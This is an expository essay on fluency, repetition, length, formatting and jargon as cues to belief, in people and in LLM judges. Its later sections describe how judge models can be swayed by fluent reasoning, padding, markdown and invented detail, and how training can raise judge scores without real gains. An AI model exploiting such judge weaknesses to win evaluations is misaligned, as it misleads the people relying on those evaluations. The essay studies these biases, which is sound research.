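Training can reverse people's tendency to treat ease as a sign of truth. In 2007 the psychologist Christian Unkelbach trained participants with feedback on statements printed in colours that were easy or hard to read. When the easy statements in training tended to be false and the hard ones true, participants later rated easy statements as less true. They also rated repeated statements as less true, although their training had involved only colour, so they seem to have learned something about the feeling of ease itself. Unkelbach concluded that people normally link ease with truth because the two usually go together in their experience.

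Bayes' rule gives the size of the link. Suppose that half of all claims are true, and that 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones are fluent. The chance that a fluent claim is true is then

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

If 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones are fluent, a reader who accepts every fluent claim and rejects every other claim will be right 60% of the time. If those shares are swapped, the same reader will be right only 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If she notices the change and starts rejecting fluent claims and accepting the rest, she gets back to 60%.

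The result also depends on how many claims are true to begin with:

| | Half of all claims are true | 80% of all claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fluent claim is true, original shares | 60% | 86% |
| Chance that a hard claim is true, original shares | 40% | 73% |
| Chance that a fluent claim is true, swapped shares | 40% | 73% |
| Chance that a hard claim is true, swapped shares | 60% | 86% |

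Ease of reading is evidence that a claim is true only if true claims are fluent more often than false ones. Rolf Reber and Unkelbach argued in 2010 that relying on fluency is justified where most fluent claims are true. That needs qualifying, because most fluent claims can be true just because most claims are. In the right-hand column, after the swap, 73% of fluent claims are still true, so a reader who believes them is usually right. But the claims that are hard to read are even more likely to be true, so she would do better to trust those more.

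There is some reason to expect a repeated claim to be true. People who get a mountain's height right all give the same number, while people who get it wrong give many different ones, so a reader will meet the right number more often than any particular wrong one. This reasoning fails when one wrong answer becomes popular. Hassan and Barber cite a survey in which nearly half of the teachers asked in Great Britain and the Netherlands believed that people use only ten percent of their brains.

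Hearing a claim twice is better evidence than hearing it once if the source is usually right and its errors are independent. If a source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the listener had no view beforehand, she should be 80% confident after one assertion and 94% confident after a second if the source has rechecked the claim independently. If the source is right only 40% of the time, the same recheck should lower her confidence from 40% to 31%. If the second assertion merely copies the first, her confidence should not change. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* develops a formal model along these lines and tests it with 4,947 people. Repetition had a substantially smaller effect where most claims were false than where most were true, so people adjust to some extent for how often the claims they hear are true.

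In the experiments with invented brands, however, people didn't adjust. Bell and colleagues marked 60% of the statements as advertising and 20% as findings from scientific studies for one group, and swapped these shares for another. The remaining 20% had no source in either group. Repetition had the same effect on both groups, and people didn't rate repeated advertising claims significantly lower than repeated claims from studies. An advertisement isn't necessarily false, so perhaps people need to learn that claims are wrong, and not only that the source wants to sell something, before they adjust.

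### The feeling of having understood

Ease can also convince people that they have learned something. In 2013 the psychologist Shana Carpenter and her colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which an instructor explained why calico cats are nearly always female. The script was the same in both, but in one she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly, while in the other she hunched over her notes and spoke haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but the two groups remembered about the same amount.

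A 2016 follow-up used a 22-minute lecture. Students again rated the polished instructor much higher, and their test scores again didn't consistently differ, but this time they weren't more confident overall about what they had learned. Polish improved students' opinion of the lecturer much more reliably than their opinion of their own understanding.

Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found a larger mismatch in physics classes at Harvard in 2019. They compared a lecture by an experienced instructor with a class on the same material in which students first struggled with the problems in small groups. Students learned more in the second kind of class but felt they had learned less. The researchers attribute this partly to the extra effort, which students took as a sign that they weren't learning. Because the classes differed in what students did as well as in how smooth the teaching was, this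 is a weaker test of polish than Carpenter's, but it does show that effort, like ease, can mislead people.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that the feeling of understanding can lead people to stop inquiring, as well as raise their confidence. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have thought about a question for long enough, and Nguyen thinks a sense of clarity often serves as this signal. When the pieces seem to fit and explanations come easily, they move on. Anyone who can produce that feeling without the understanding can therefore stop them from inquiring further. His examples include conspiracy theories, which offer an explanation for everything, and bureaucratic measures, which reduce a messy situation to a clean number.

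If Nguyen is right, the problem is worse than the modest size of the illusory truth effect suggests. The councillor may give a clear report only a little extra credit, but if its clarity also makes her stop reading before she reaches the table whose figures don't add up, she loses her only chance of finding the error. Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that are too satisfying, much as people learn to be wary of food engineered to taste good. But real understanding also feels clear, and a reader who distrusts every clear explanation will waste a lot of time on bad writing.

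### Fluency effects that failed to replicate

If people stop thinking when something is easy to read, making it harder to read might get them to think more. A well-known 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues seemed to show this. They gave students trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind, but the right answer is five. Students who saw the questions in a hard-to-read font made fewer mistakes.

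The finding that a hard-to-read font makes people reason better didn't hold up. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment. People took slightly longer with the hard-to-read font but didn't give more correct answers. This removes evidence that many people would have cited for Nguyen's claim, but it doesn't refute the claim, since a hard-to-read font is very different from a confusing argument. It also means that printing a report badly won't make people read it more carefully.

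Results on accents are also weak. Hassan and Barber cite research in which people rated spoken statements as truer when the speech was easy to understand, but experiments by Souza and Markman in 2013 and by Stocker in 2017 found no effect of a foreign accent on belief. High colour contrast seems to make statements more believable, though the reviewer of the meta-analysis notes that its effect is smaller than that of repetition. The same reviewer warns against concluding that ease of seeing matters less than ease of understanding. The studies haven't made the two feel equally easy, which that comparison would require.

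The evidence that repetition makes claims more believable is therefore much stronger than the evidence for other kinds of ease. We shouldn't expect every change that makes a text easier to read to make it more believable, especially since readers sometimes rate obscure text highly, and headings and bullet points have effects of their own.

### Predictable text and LLM judges

A language model has no measurable equivalent of a reader's feeling of ease, but it does assign a probability to each word given the words before it. From these probabilities researchers calculate *perplexity*, which is low when the text is predictable. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

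perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, roughly as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. In practice the units are often parts of words. Like human fluency, perplexity depends on both the text and the reader, and phrases that were common in a model's training text tend to have low perplexity.

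Perplexity is only partly comparable to the ease a person feels when reading, because researchers calculate it from a model's outputs. People go wrong when a claim feels easy to process and they take that ease as a sign that it is true. Nobody has shown that a language model makes a similar mistake. If an LLM judge favours predictable text, the reason may be that such text resembles the answers raters preferred during its training, or that it is often better.

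There is some evidence that LLM judges favour text they find predictable. In 2024 Koki Wataoka and colleagues compared the verdicts of several models with human verdicts on the same pairs of chatbot answers. The models favoured low-perplexity answers, meaning those more predictable to the model, more than people did, whether or not the model had written them. This could explain *self-preference*, the tendency of an LLM judge to rate its own answers above other models' answers when human judges see no difference. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so a judge that prefers predictable text would tend to rate its own answers higher.

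Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng proposed a different explanation in the same year. They found that models could often tell their own summaries from those of others, and that models trained to do this better also favoured their own summaries more. Predictability could explain both the recognition and the preference, so the two explanations may both be right. A third possibility is that some self-preference is justified. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested models on questions with known answers and found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was correct, though these models still tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong.

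Repetition in a prompt can also affect a model. In 2023, Lewis Griffin and colleagues ran the illusory truth experiment with 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, each produced by prompting a language model. The model gave higher truth ratings to statements it had already rated for something else, such as interest. As with people in some of the experiments above, the effect disappeared if the first rating had also been about truth. This similarity may arise partly because the model learned from text written by people and reproduces how they answer. The model also had the earlier statement in its prompt, whereas a person has only a memory of it. The study tested one model from early 2023, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

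### Fluent reasoning that supports wrong answers

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Seeing this reasoning should help a judge, who then has more to check. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether it does. They had models answer factual and mathematical questions, then asked LLM judges whether they were certain that each answer was correct. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and had to reply without reasoning first.

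In one set of factual questions, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4% of the answers right. These are the shares that four judges accepted, worked out from the figures of Tu and colleagues:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers accepted, answer alone | Right answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 87% | 94% | 97% |
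| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% | 92% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% | 78% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% | 74% | 98% |

When GPT-4o saw only the answers, it accepted right answers 77 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it also saw the reasoning, the gap was 9 points. So the reasoning made the judges more lenient and also removed most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Repetition does not affect people who know the facts nearly this much. But repetition adds no argument, whereas the reasoning gave the judges apparent grounds for changing their verdicts, so its effect is closer to persuasion than to illusory truth.

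Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, got only 23.2% of the same kind of questions right. The effects of its reasoning varied more from judge to judge. When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, it accepted 88.0% of these answers after seeing the reasoning, up from 57.8% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, and its verdicts became more accurate. In one example, the reasoning placed a Green Day song on the wrong album and then included a plausible story about which fan had appeared in the video. Stronger judges can apparently use such mistakes to reject an answer, at least when the mistakes are easy to see. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning misled every judge because it looked plausible and well organised even when it was wrong.

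On school mathematics problems where DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 95.6% of the time, showing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 66.4% to 95.0%. Accuracy rose because GPT-4o began accepting almost every answer, and almost every answer was right. Testing only on easy questions like these would have hidden its tendency to accept wrong answers when shown the reasoning.

To find out what in the reasoning mattered, the researchers added four true but irrelevant statements to it, such as the boiling point of water and the number of bones in the body. The answers stayed the same. When these statements came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. They had less effect at the end of the reasoning, where GPT-4o's rate fell to 39.2%. False statements usually lowered acceptance more than true ones, but adding more false statements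 didn't consistently lower it further.

Tu and colleagues call this a test of fluency, though it changes how coherent the reasoning is more than how easy each sentence is to read. Some of the drop may be reasonable, since a teacher would probably lose some confidence in a pupil who began a history answer with the boiling point of water. But when the statements appeared at the start, DeepSeek-V3.1, acting as the judge, accepted just 1% of the answers, although 44.8% of the answers were right.

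## Length, detail and formatting

The reasoning that led GPT-4o to accept wrong answers also made them longer, and length alone can persuade. A reader who can't check a piece of work can still see how long it is, how many reasons it gives and whether it has headings.

Length is a plausible cue because it equals the number of points in a text multiplied by the average number of words per point. The councillor's sixty-page report may contain five times as much analysis as the twelve-page one, or the same analysis in five times as many words. Length is a better guide to the amount of analysis when reports differ more in their number of points than in their words per point. If the two vary independently and by equal proportions, length and the number of points correlate at 0.71 (on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same). If words per point vary twice as much, the correlation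 falls to 0.45. Software that turns a paragraph into a page on request probably lowers it further. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that the points are right.

### Effort and the number of arguments

A long text also looks like a lot of work, and people tend to value things more when they think someone worked hard on them. In 2004, Justin Kruger and his colleagues showed people the same poem but told some it had taken 4 hours to write and others 18. The second group rated it higher and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In a similar experiment with paintings, self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did. In a third, using pictures of medieval armour, effort mattered more when the picture was blurry, so people seem to rely on effort more when quality is hard to see. But Ignazio Ziano and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated the poem and painting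 experiments in 2023.

In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested when people rely on the number of arguments. Students read either three or nine arguments, strong or weak, for making final-year students at their university pass a comprehensive exam. Some learned that the exam might start soon enough to affect them, and others that it was ten years away. Students who wouldn't have to sit the exam were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who might have to sit it were more persuaded by nine than by three only when the arguments were strong.

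Petty and Cacioppo explain this with the *elaboration likelihood model*, in which elaboration means thinking about the arguments themselves. People who are motivated and able to do so are persuaded by good arguments (the "central route"). Those who lack either motivation or ability tend to rely on simple cues, such as the number of arguments or who is making them (the "peripheral route"). Most people do some of both. The exam experiment varied only motivation, but in 1985 Wendy Wood and colleagues reported a similar result for knowledge. Longer messages were more persuasive to people who could recall little about the issue.

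A councillor choosing a flood scheme is motivated to choose well, since she has to live with the result. But when she reaches a chapter of equations, she may still judge it by its length. Telling her to take the decision more seriously wouldn't help, because the problem is that she doesn't know any hydrology.

### Longer explanations from language models

Language models can produce long explanations for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects readers. Three models answered exam or trivia questions, then each wrote explanations of various lengths for its answers. Because the answers were already fixed, a longer explanation couldn't make them more likely to be right.

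In this experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that the model's answer was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident when the explanation was long.

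In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured the chance that a person rates a random right answer higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' internal probabilities scored much higher, about 0.75 to 0.78 in a related experiment, so the models had useful information that their explanations didn't convey.

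These participants knew little about the subjects. On the exam questions, they could give their own answer after seeing the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A physicist reading a long explanation of a physics problem might well use the extra text to find a mistake. The models were much weaker than those of 2026, but better models wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because a model that is wrong less often can still explain its mistakes at length.

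### What public votes reward

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking of models. *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024 by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, estimated how much length and formatting affected the votes. It used a form of *style control*, which predicts each vote from which models were competing and how their answers differed in length, lists, headings and bold text.

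These are the estimated weights, which LMSYS scaled so that they can be compared:

| Feature | All four features together | Formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Length had by far the largest weight. If the figures are changes in log odds per standard deviation, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is a standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time. A model whose answer had a standard deviation more lists would win less than 51% of the time. Lists seem to matter more when the analysis leaves out length, because longer answers tend to have more lists.

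A preference of this size can still change a close ranking. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The leading model stayed first. Several models had shared 6th place, so a small change in score could move a model many places. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only from 16th to 14th, so formatting also mattered more for some models than you would expect from its small weights.

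Voters weren't necessarily wrong to prefer longer answers. LMSYS points out that its analysis is observational and that something else, such as working through a problem step by step, may make answers both longer and better. Some of the 0.249 weight on length therefore probably reflects content, and correcting for all of it may penalise models that write more because they have more to say. The weights also describe the models and voters of 2024. A later LMArena analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to the features because newer models had become more expressive.

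LLM judges seem to have given length even more weight than these voters did. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated what an LLM judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. This correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But the Arena ranking also rewards length, so the corrected ranking may still reward it too.

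### The same content with and without formatting

An experiment can avoid the problem with the votes by keeping the content the same. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in *markdown*, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders. They could choose either answer or call a tie, which was the correct verdict.

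The score is the share of verdicts for the markdown answer minus the share for the plain one. It runs from −1 to +1, and a judge scores zero if it always calls a tie or chooses each version equally often. A judge that never calls a tie scores +0.76 if it chooses markdown 88% of the time and plain prose 12%.

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics and reasoning | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
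| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown, but none favoured either position by more than 0.04 when Soumik showed them two identical answers. Earlier research had found large effects of position, so such weaknesses can shrink as models change. Developers have released newer models since Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so the scores in the table may also be out of date.

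It would be odd to call the judges' preference for markdown a bias if people shared it. To find out whether they do, Soumik and one volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Llama, the lowest of the four at 73%, looks closer to the people than it was, because it called most of the other pairs ties and chose plain prose only 3% of the time.

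Two people are far too few to establish what readers in general prefer. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points, but that doesn't reflect how much other readers might differ from these two. One of the two knew what the study was testing, and a reader can always see which version has bullet points. The small formatting weights in the Chatbot Arena votes fit the idea that people care less about markdown than these judges did, although the two studies measured different things.

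Some of the preference for markdown seems reasonable, because most of the judges favoured it much more in mathematics than in creative writing. Numbered steps make a calculation easier to follow but do little for a short story. Preferring the clearer of two answers with the same content also does no harm. The experiment didn't test the harmful case, in which a judge prefers a well-formatted wrong answer to a plain right one.

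### Detail against accuracy

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared how much a judge penalizes factual errors with how much it penalizes changes of style. They made several versions of one model's answers to 500 questions, changing all the answers in a single way each time. For one version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. For the others, they had a language model rewrite the answers in a different style without changing or removing any factual claims. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each version with answers from an older model.

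| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These are percentages of the original score, so a model that had won 40% of its comparisons would win about 35% after the factual errors and 15% after the shortening. The heavy penalty for sarcasm makes sense because the rewriting prompt asked for an obnoxious and irritating tone. The penalty for brevity is harder to justify, unless the shortening also removed useful explanation.

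The judge penalized errors only slightly, perhaps because it noticed them but gave them little weight, or perhaps because it missed them. Any judge can see that an answer is short or rude, but it needs to know the subject to notice when an answer says a condition never holds and it always does. The experiment can't separate these two causes, which need different remedies.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges for an overall score and separate scores for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. They take this as a sign that style largely decided the overall score, but a judge that first formed a general impression and then scored style to match it would produce the same correlation. The altered answers are therefore stronger evidence.

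SOS-Bench combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety to compare judges' preferences with known answers. After preference training with DPO, one model's score with the LLM judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its safety score also rose, from 43.9 to 48.9, but its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Another model's score with the judge rose from 9.2 to 13.8, while its scores for knowledge and instruction following each fell by about two points and its safety score barely changed. A large gain with the judge can therefore come with little or no gain in what the tests measure.

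Feuer and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they conclude that judges' preferences don't correlate with these measures. In public rankings of eight leading models, an LLM judge's ranking correlated at 0.40 and 0.51 with two rankings based on questions with known answers. With only eight models, correlations of that size are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

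A judge can also favour a detailed answer when the evidence in front of it contradicts the detail. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judge models that read both pictures and text. Each judge was given a picture, a question about it and two answers, and its choice counted as correct if it matched a human's. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the picture didn't show the name, while the other answer gave a name and described it as carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model answered that the picture didn't show one when asked the question directly.

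Zou and colleagues then removed the pictures. On one set of questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge was relying mostly on the text of the answers.

To find out what in the text the judge was using, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning that it gave more explanation, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 59 percentage points higher when people had preferred the more informative answer than when they had preferred the less informative one. People had preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs, which implies that GPT-4o's accuracy was about 85% in the first case and about 26% in the second. As in the councillor's crossed test, the judge looks competent overall because the misleading cases are in the minority. When Zou and colleagues made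 the two cases equally common, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%.

The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the study treats every human choice as correct. If a careless annotator rejected the better, more informative answer, a judge that chose it would be marked wrong. But carelessness is unlikely to explain an accuracy of 26%.

Length explains only part of this effect. When Zou and colleagues made the two answers equally long, the gap fell from 59.0 points to 44.6 for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Specific claims seem to appeal to these judges even when they add no length, and a short answer can still contain an invented name. A shared word limit would therefore remove some of the advantage of saying more, but it wouldn't stop writers from making things up.

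### When length is a fair cue

A longer answer is often better because it contains more information. Soumik tested whether judges can tell added information from padding. In one test, a model rewrote 50 answers to add elaboration but no new facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. In the other, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer versions did contain more information.

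| Judge | Preference for the longer answer when it adds no facts (−1 to +1) | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |

A judge that simply picked the longer text would score 100% in the right-hand column, so that column alone can't show why a judge chose the complete answer. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o nearly always chose the complete answer while showing little or no preference for padding, so they must have responded to something other than length. The two Gemini models and Llama rewarded length in both tests. LLM judges therefore don't share a general preference for long answers, and anyone who uses one should test that particular model.

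The padding test is flawed because the rewritten version was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored the judges on which answer was longer, so in those pairs a judge that chose the longer answer was choosing the original rather than a padded one. The cut answers were also easy to spot because they lacked more than half of their text. A harder test would compare a padded answer with a shorter one that included one extra important point.

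*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, late September 2026), the largest recent study of judges, found that the value of length also depends on the task. In the study, 21 language models compared 50,013 pairs of answers. They gave an overall verdict on each pair and separately compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. This design resembles the lens model, with the attributes as cues and each judge's weights estimated from its overall verdicts.

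Excluding two models that strongly favoured one position, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 thought the same plan was more specific. The judges often saw the same differences but disagreed about how much they mattered. Agreement was lower on some attributes that require checking, including factual accuracy (64%), so judges that agree on which answer is more detailed may still disagree on which is right.

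Cao and colleagues also checked whether longer answers were marked as better in each of their data sources. Longer answers tended to be marked as better in Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers ranked by a language model, but as worse in PPE Best-of-K, which contains repeated attempts at questions with checkable answers. One possible reason is that a model writes more when it has trouble solving a problem, whereas a longer reply to an open question may cover more of what the person asked. Similarly, the longer of the councillor's two reports is worth more if it covers streets or storms that the shorter one leaves out, but not if the extra pages only go over the same forecast.

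## Technical language, equations and obscurity

The councillor can't follow the chapter of equations in the longer flood report. She might trust the report less as a result, since people tend to believe text slightly more when it's easy to read, or she might trust it more because the mathematics looks like something only an expert could have written. Experiments support both reactions. People have rated explanations higher when they mentioned the brain for no good reason, and research summaries higher when they contained a meaningless equation. But they have also thought less of writers who used long words needlessly.

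### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) tested good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings, each with and without added neuroscience. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, was circular. The added neuroscience was that brain scans link the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. This shows roughly where something happens in the brain but not why people make the mistake, so it shouldn't improve either explanation.

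The participants were 81 people without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience to bad explanations raised the ratings given by the untrained people and the students, but not those given by the experts. The experts rated good explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

The versions with neuroscience were also longer, and length can persuade by itself. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) therefore tested long and short versions of each kind. On a scale from −3 to +3, people rated good explanations 0.71 points above bad ones, explanations with neuroscience 0.23 above those without, and long ones 0.22 above short ones. So neuroscience had an effect separate from length, but the quality of the explanation mattered about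 three times as much.

In a second experiment, people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one or called them equal.

| Which explanation mentioned neuroscience | Share of trials on which people chose the good one |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

The abstract describes people as generally successful except in the last case. But even then they chose the good explanation on just over half of the trials, compared with the third expected from picking at random among three options. The drop came mainly from the undergraduates. Among online workers, the last case didn't differ reliably from the case with no neuroscience.

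Weisberg and colleagues think that neuroscience hides the faults of a bad explanation. Their results also fit a simpler account, in which people give any explanation a small ratings bonus if it mentions the brain. In the rating experiment, the bonus was not reliably larger for bad explanations than for good ones, so discernment didn't fall. A fixed bonus can still cause wrong choices when only the weaker item receives it, as in the councillor's crossed test. The 2008 study found a larger bonus for bad explanations, which favours the idea that neuroscience hides faults, but a later, larger study did not find this difference.

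A third experiment compared plain mentions of "brain scans" with technical terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe". Both versions averaged 0.29, against −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience, which came from the first experiment's data. The technical vocabulary therefore added nothing. (The paper is inconsistent about its sample sizes. The abstract gives 322, 255 and 159 people for the three experiments, and the methods sections give 381, 260 and 170.)

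People may be impressed by an explanation's reference to a more basic science rather than by its jargon, even when the reference explains nothing. A 2016 study reported a preference for such explanations across several sciences. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat that study. But the attempt also found no significant preference for good explanations over bad ones, so it may have been too weak to detect much.

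People may also mistake a new term for a cause. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that added an empty label, like that of Molière's doctor, who says opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Naming a brain area could have the same effect. In the 2015 experiments, one of the four explanations kept its neuroscience in a separate sentence, and the neuroscience made little difference in that case. Several participants pointed out that nothing connected the frontal lobe to the finding.

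### What held up in later studies

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants. They describe the effects of neuroscience explanations on people's judgments as typically small or moderate, and say that understanding doesn't objectively change. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or how well they thought they understood than when they gave jury verdicts or rated how convincing something was. It was also stronger for text than for brain images.

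A widely noticed paper, *Seeing is believing* (2008), reported that people rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when a brain image accompanied them. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated one of its experiments ten times, with 1,971 people in total. Participants read a news article about using brain scans as lie detectors, with or without a picture of a brain, and rated their agreement with its conclusion on a four-point scale. Across the replications and the original experiment, the picture raised agreement by an estimated 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), about a quarter of the original estimate.

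The same researchers repeated the 2008 experiment on wording five times, using only the bad explanations. When they pooled these results with the original, neuroscience wording raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, so readers hadn't simply become wary of brain science. The comparison with the pictures isn't quite fair, though, because the news article's text already discussed neuroscience, and a picture may add little.

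The results also depend on which explanation people read. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) used the example about overestimating what others know with 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one version from −2 to +2.

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
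|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the plain good explanation got the highest rating, and adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered that rating by more than half a point. The ranking varied from class to class and settled only after about 400 ratings, so any single class could have given a misleading result.

This surprised the researchers, so they ran a preregistered online study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. It used all 18 findings and drew 430 of the planned 1,000 participants. Neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with little scientific training, but the effect shrank as expertise grew. By the study's estimates, it disappears somewhere between a science degree and a PhD in neuroscience or a related field.

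But expertise didn't reliably make people better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Even some of the most senior participants rated circular explanations two or three out of three. The experts had learned to discount one irrelevant cue, which is a narrower skill than recognising that an explanation explains nothing.

### Meaningless equations and needlessly long words

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested the effect of mathematics directly. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He chose one abstract at random and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects, and the equation's symbols didn't correspond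 to anything in them.

Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. This is how much the equation added on average:

| Field of degree | People | Points added by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The figures for the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 papers as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation, but he didn't measure anyone's mathematical skill. People who choose a science degree may also differ from others in ways besides mathematical training.

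However, a 2006 study by the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer seems to show that complex wording can make readers think less of a writer. He took essays by applicants to graduate school and replaced ordinary words with longer ones from a thesaurus. The more complex the vocabulary, the less willing readers were to admit the applicant. In another experiment, he simplified a dissertation abstract full of long words, which made readers think its author more intelligent. He also showed students one of two translations of a passage by the philosopher René Descartes. Those who read the more complex translation judged the author less intelligent, whether or not they knew who he was.

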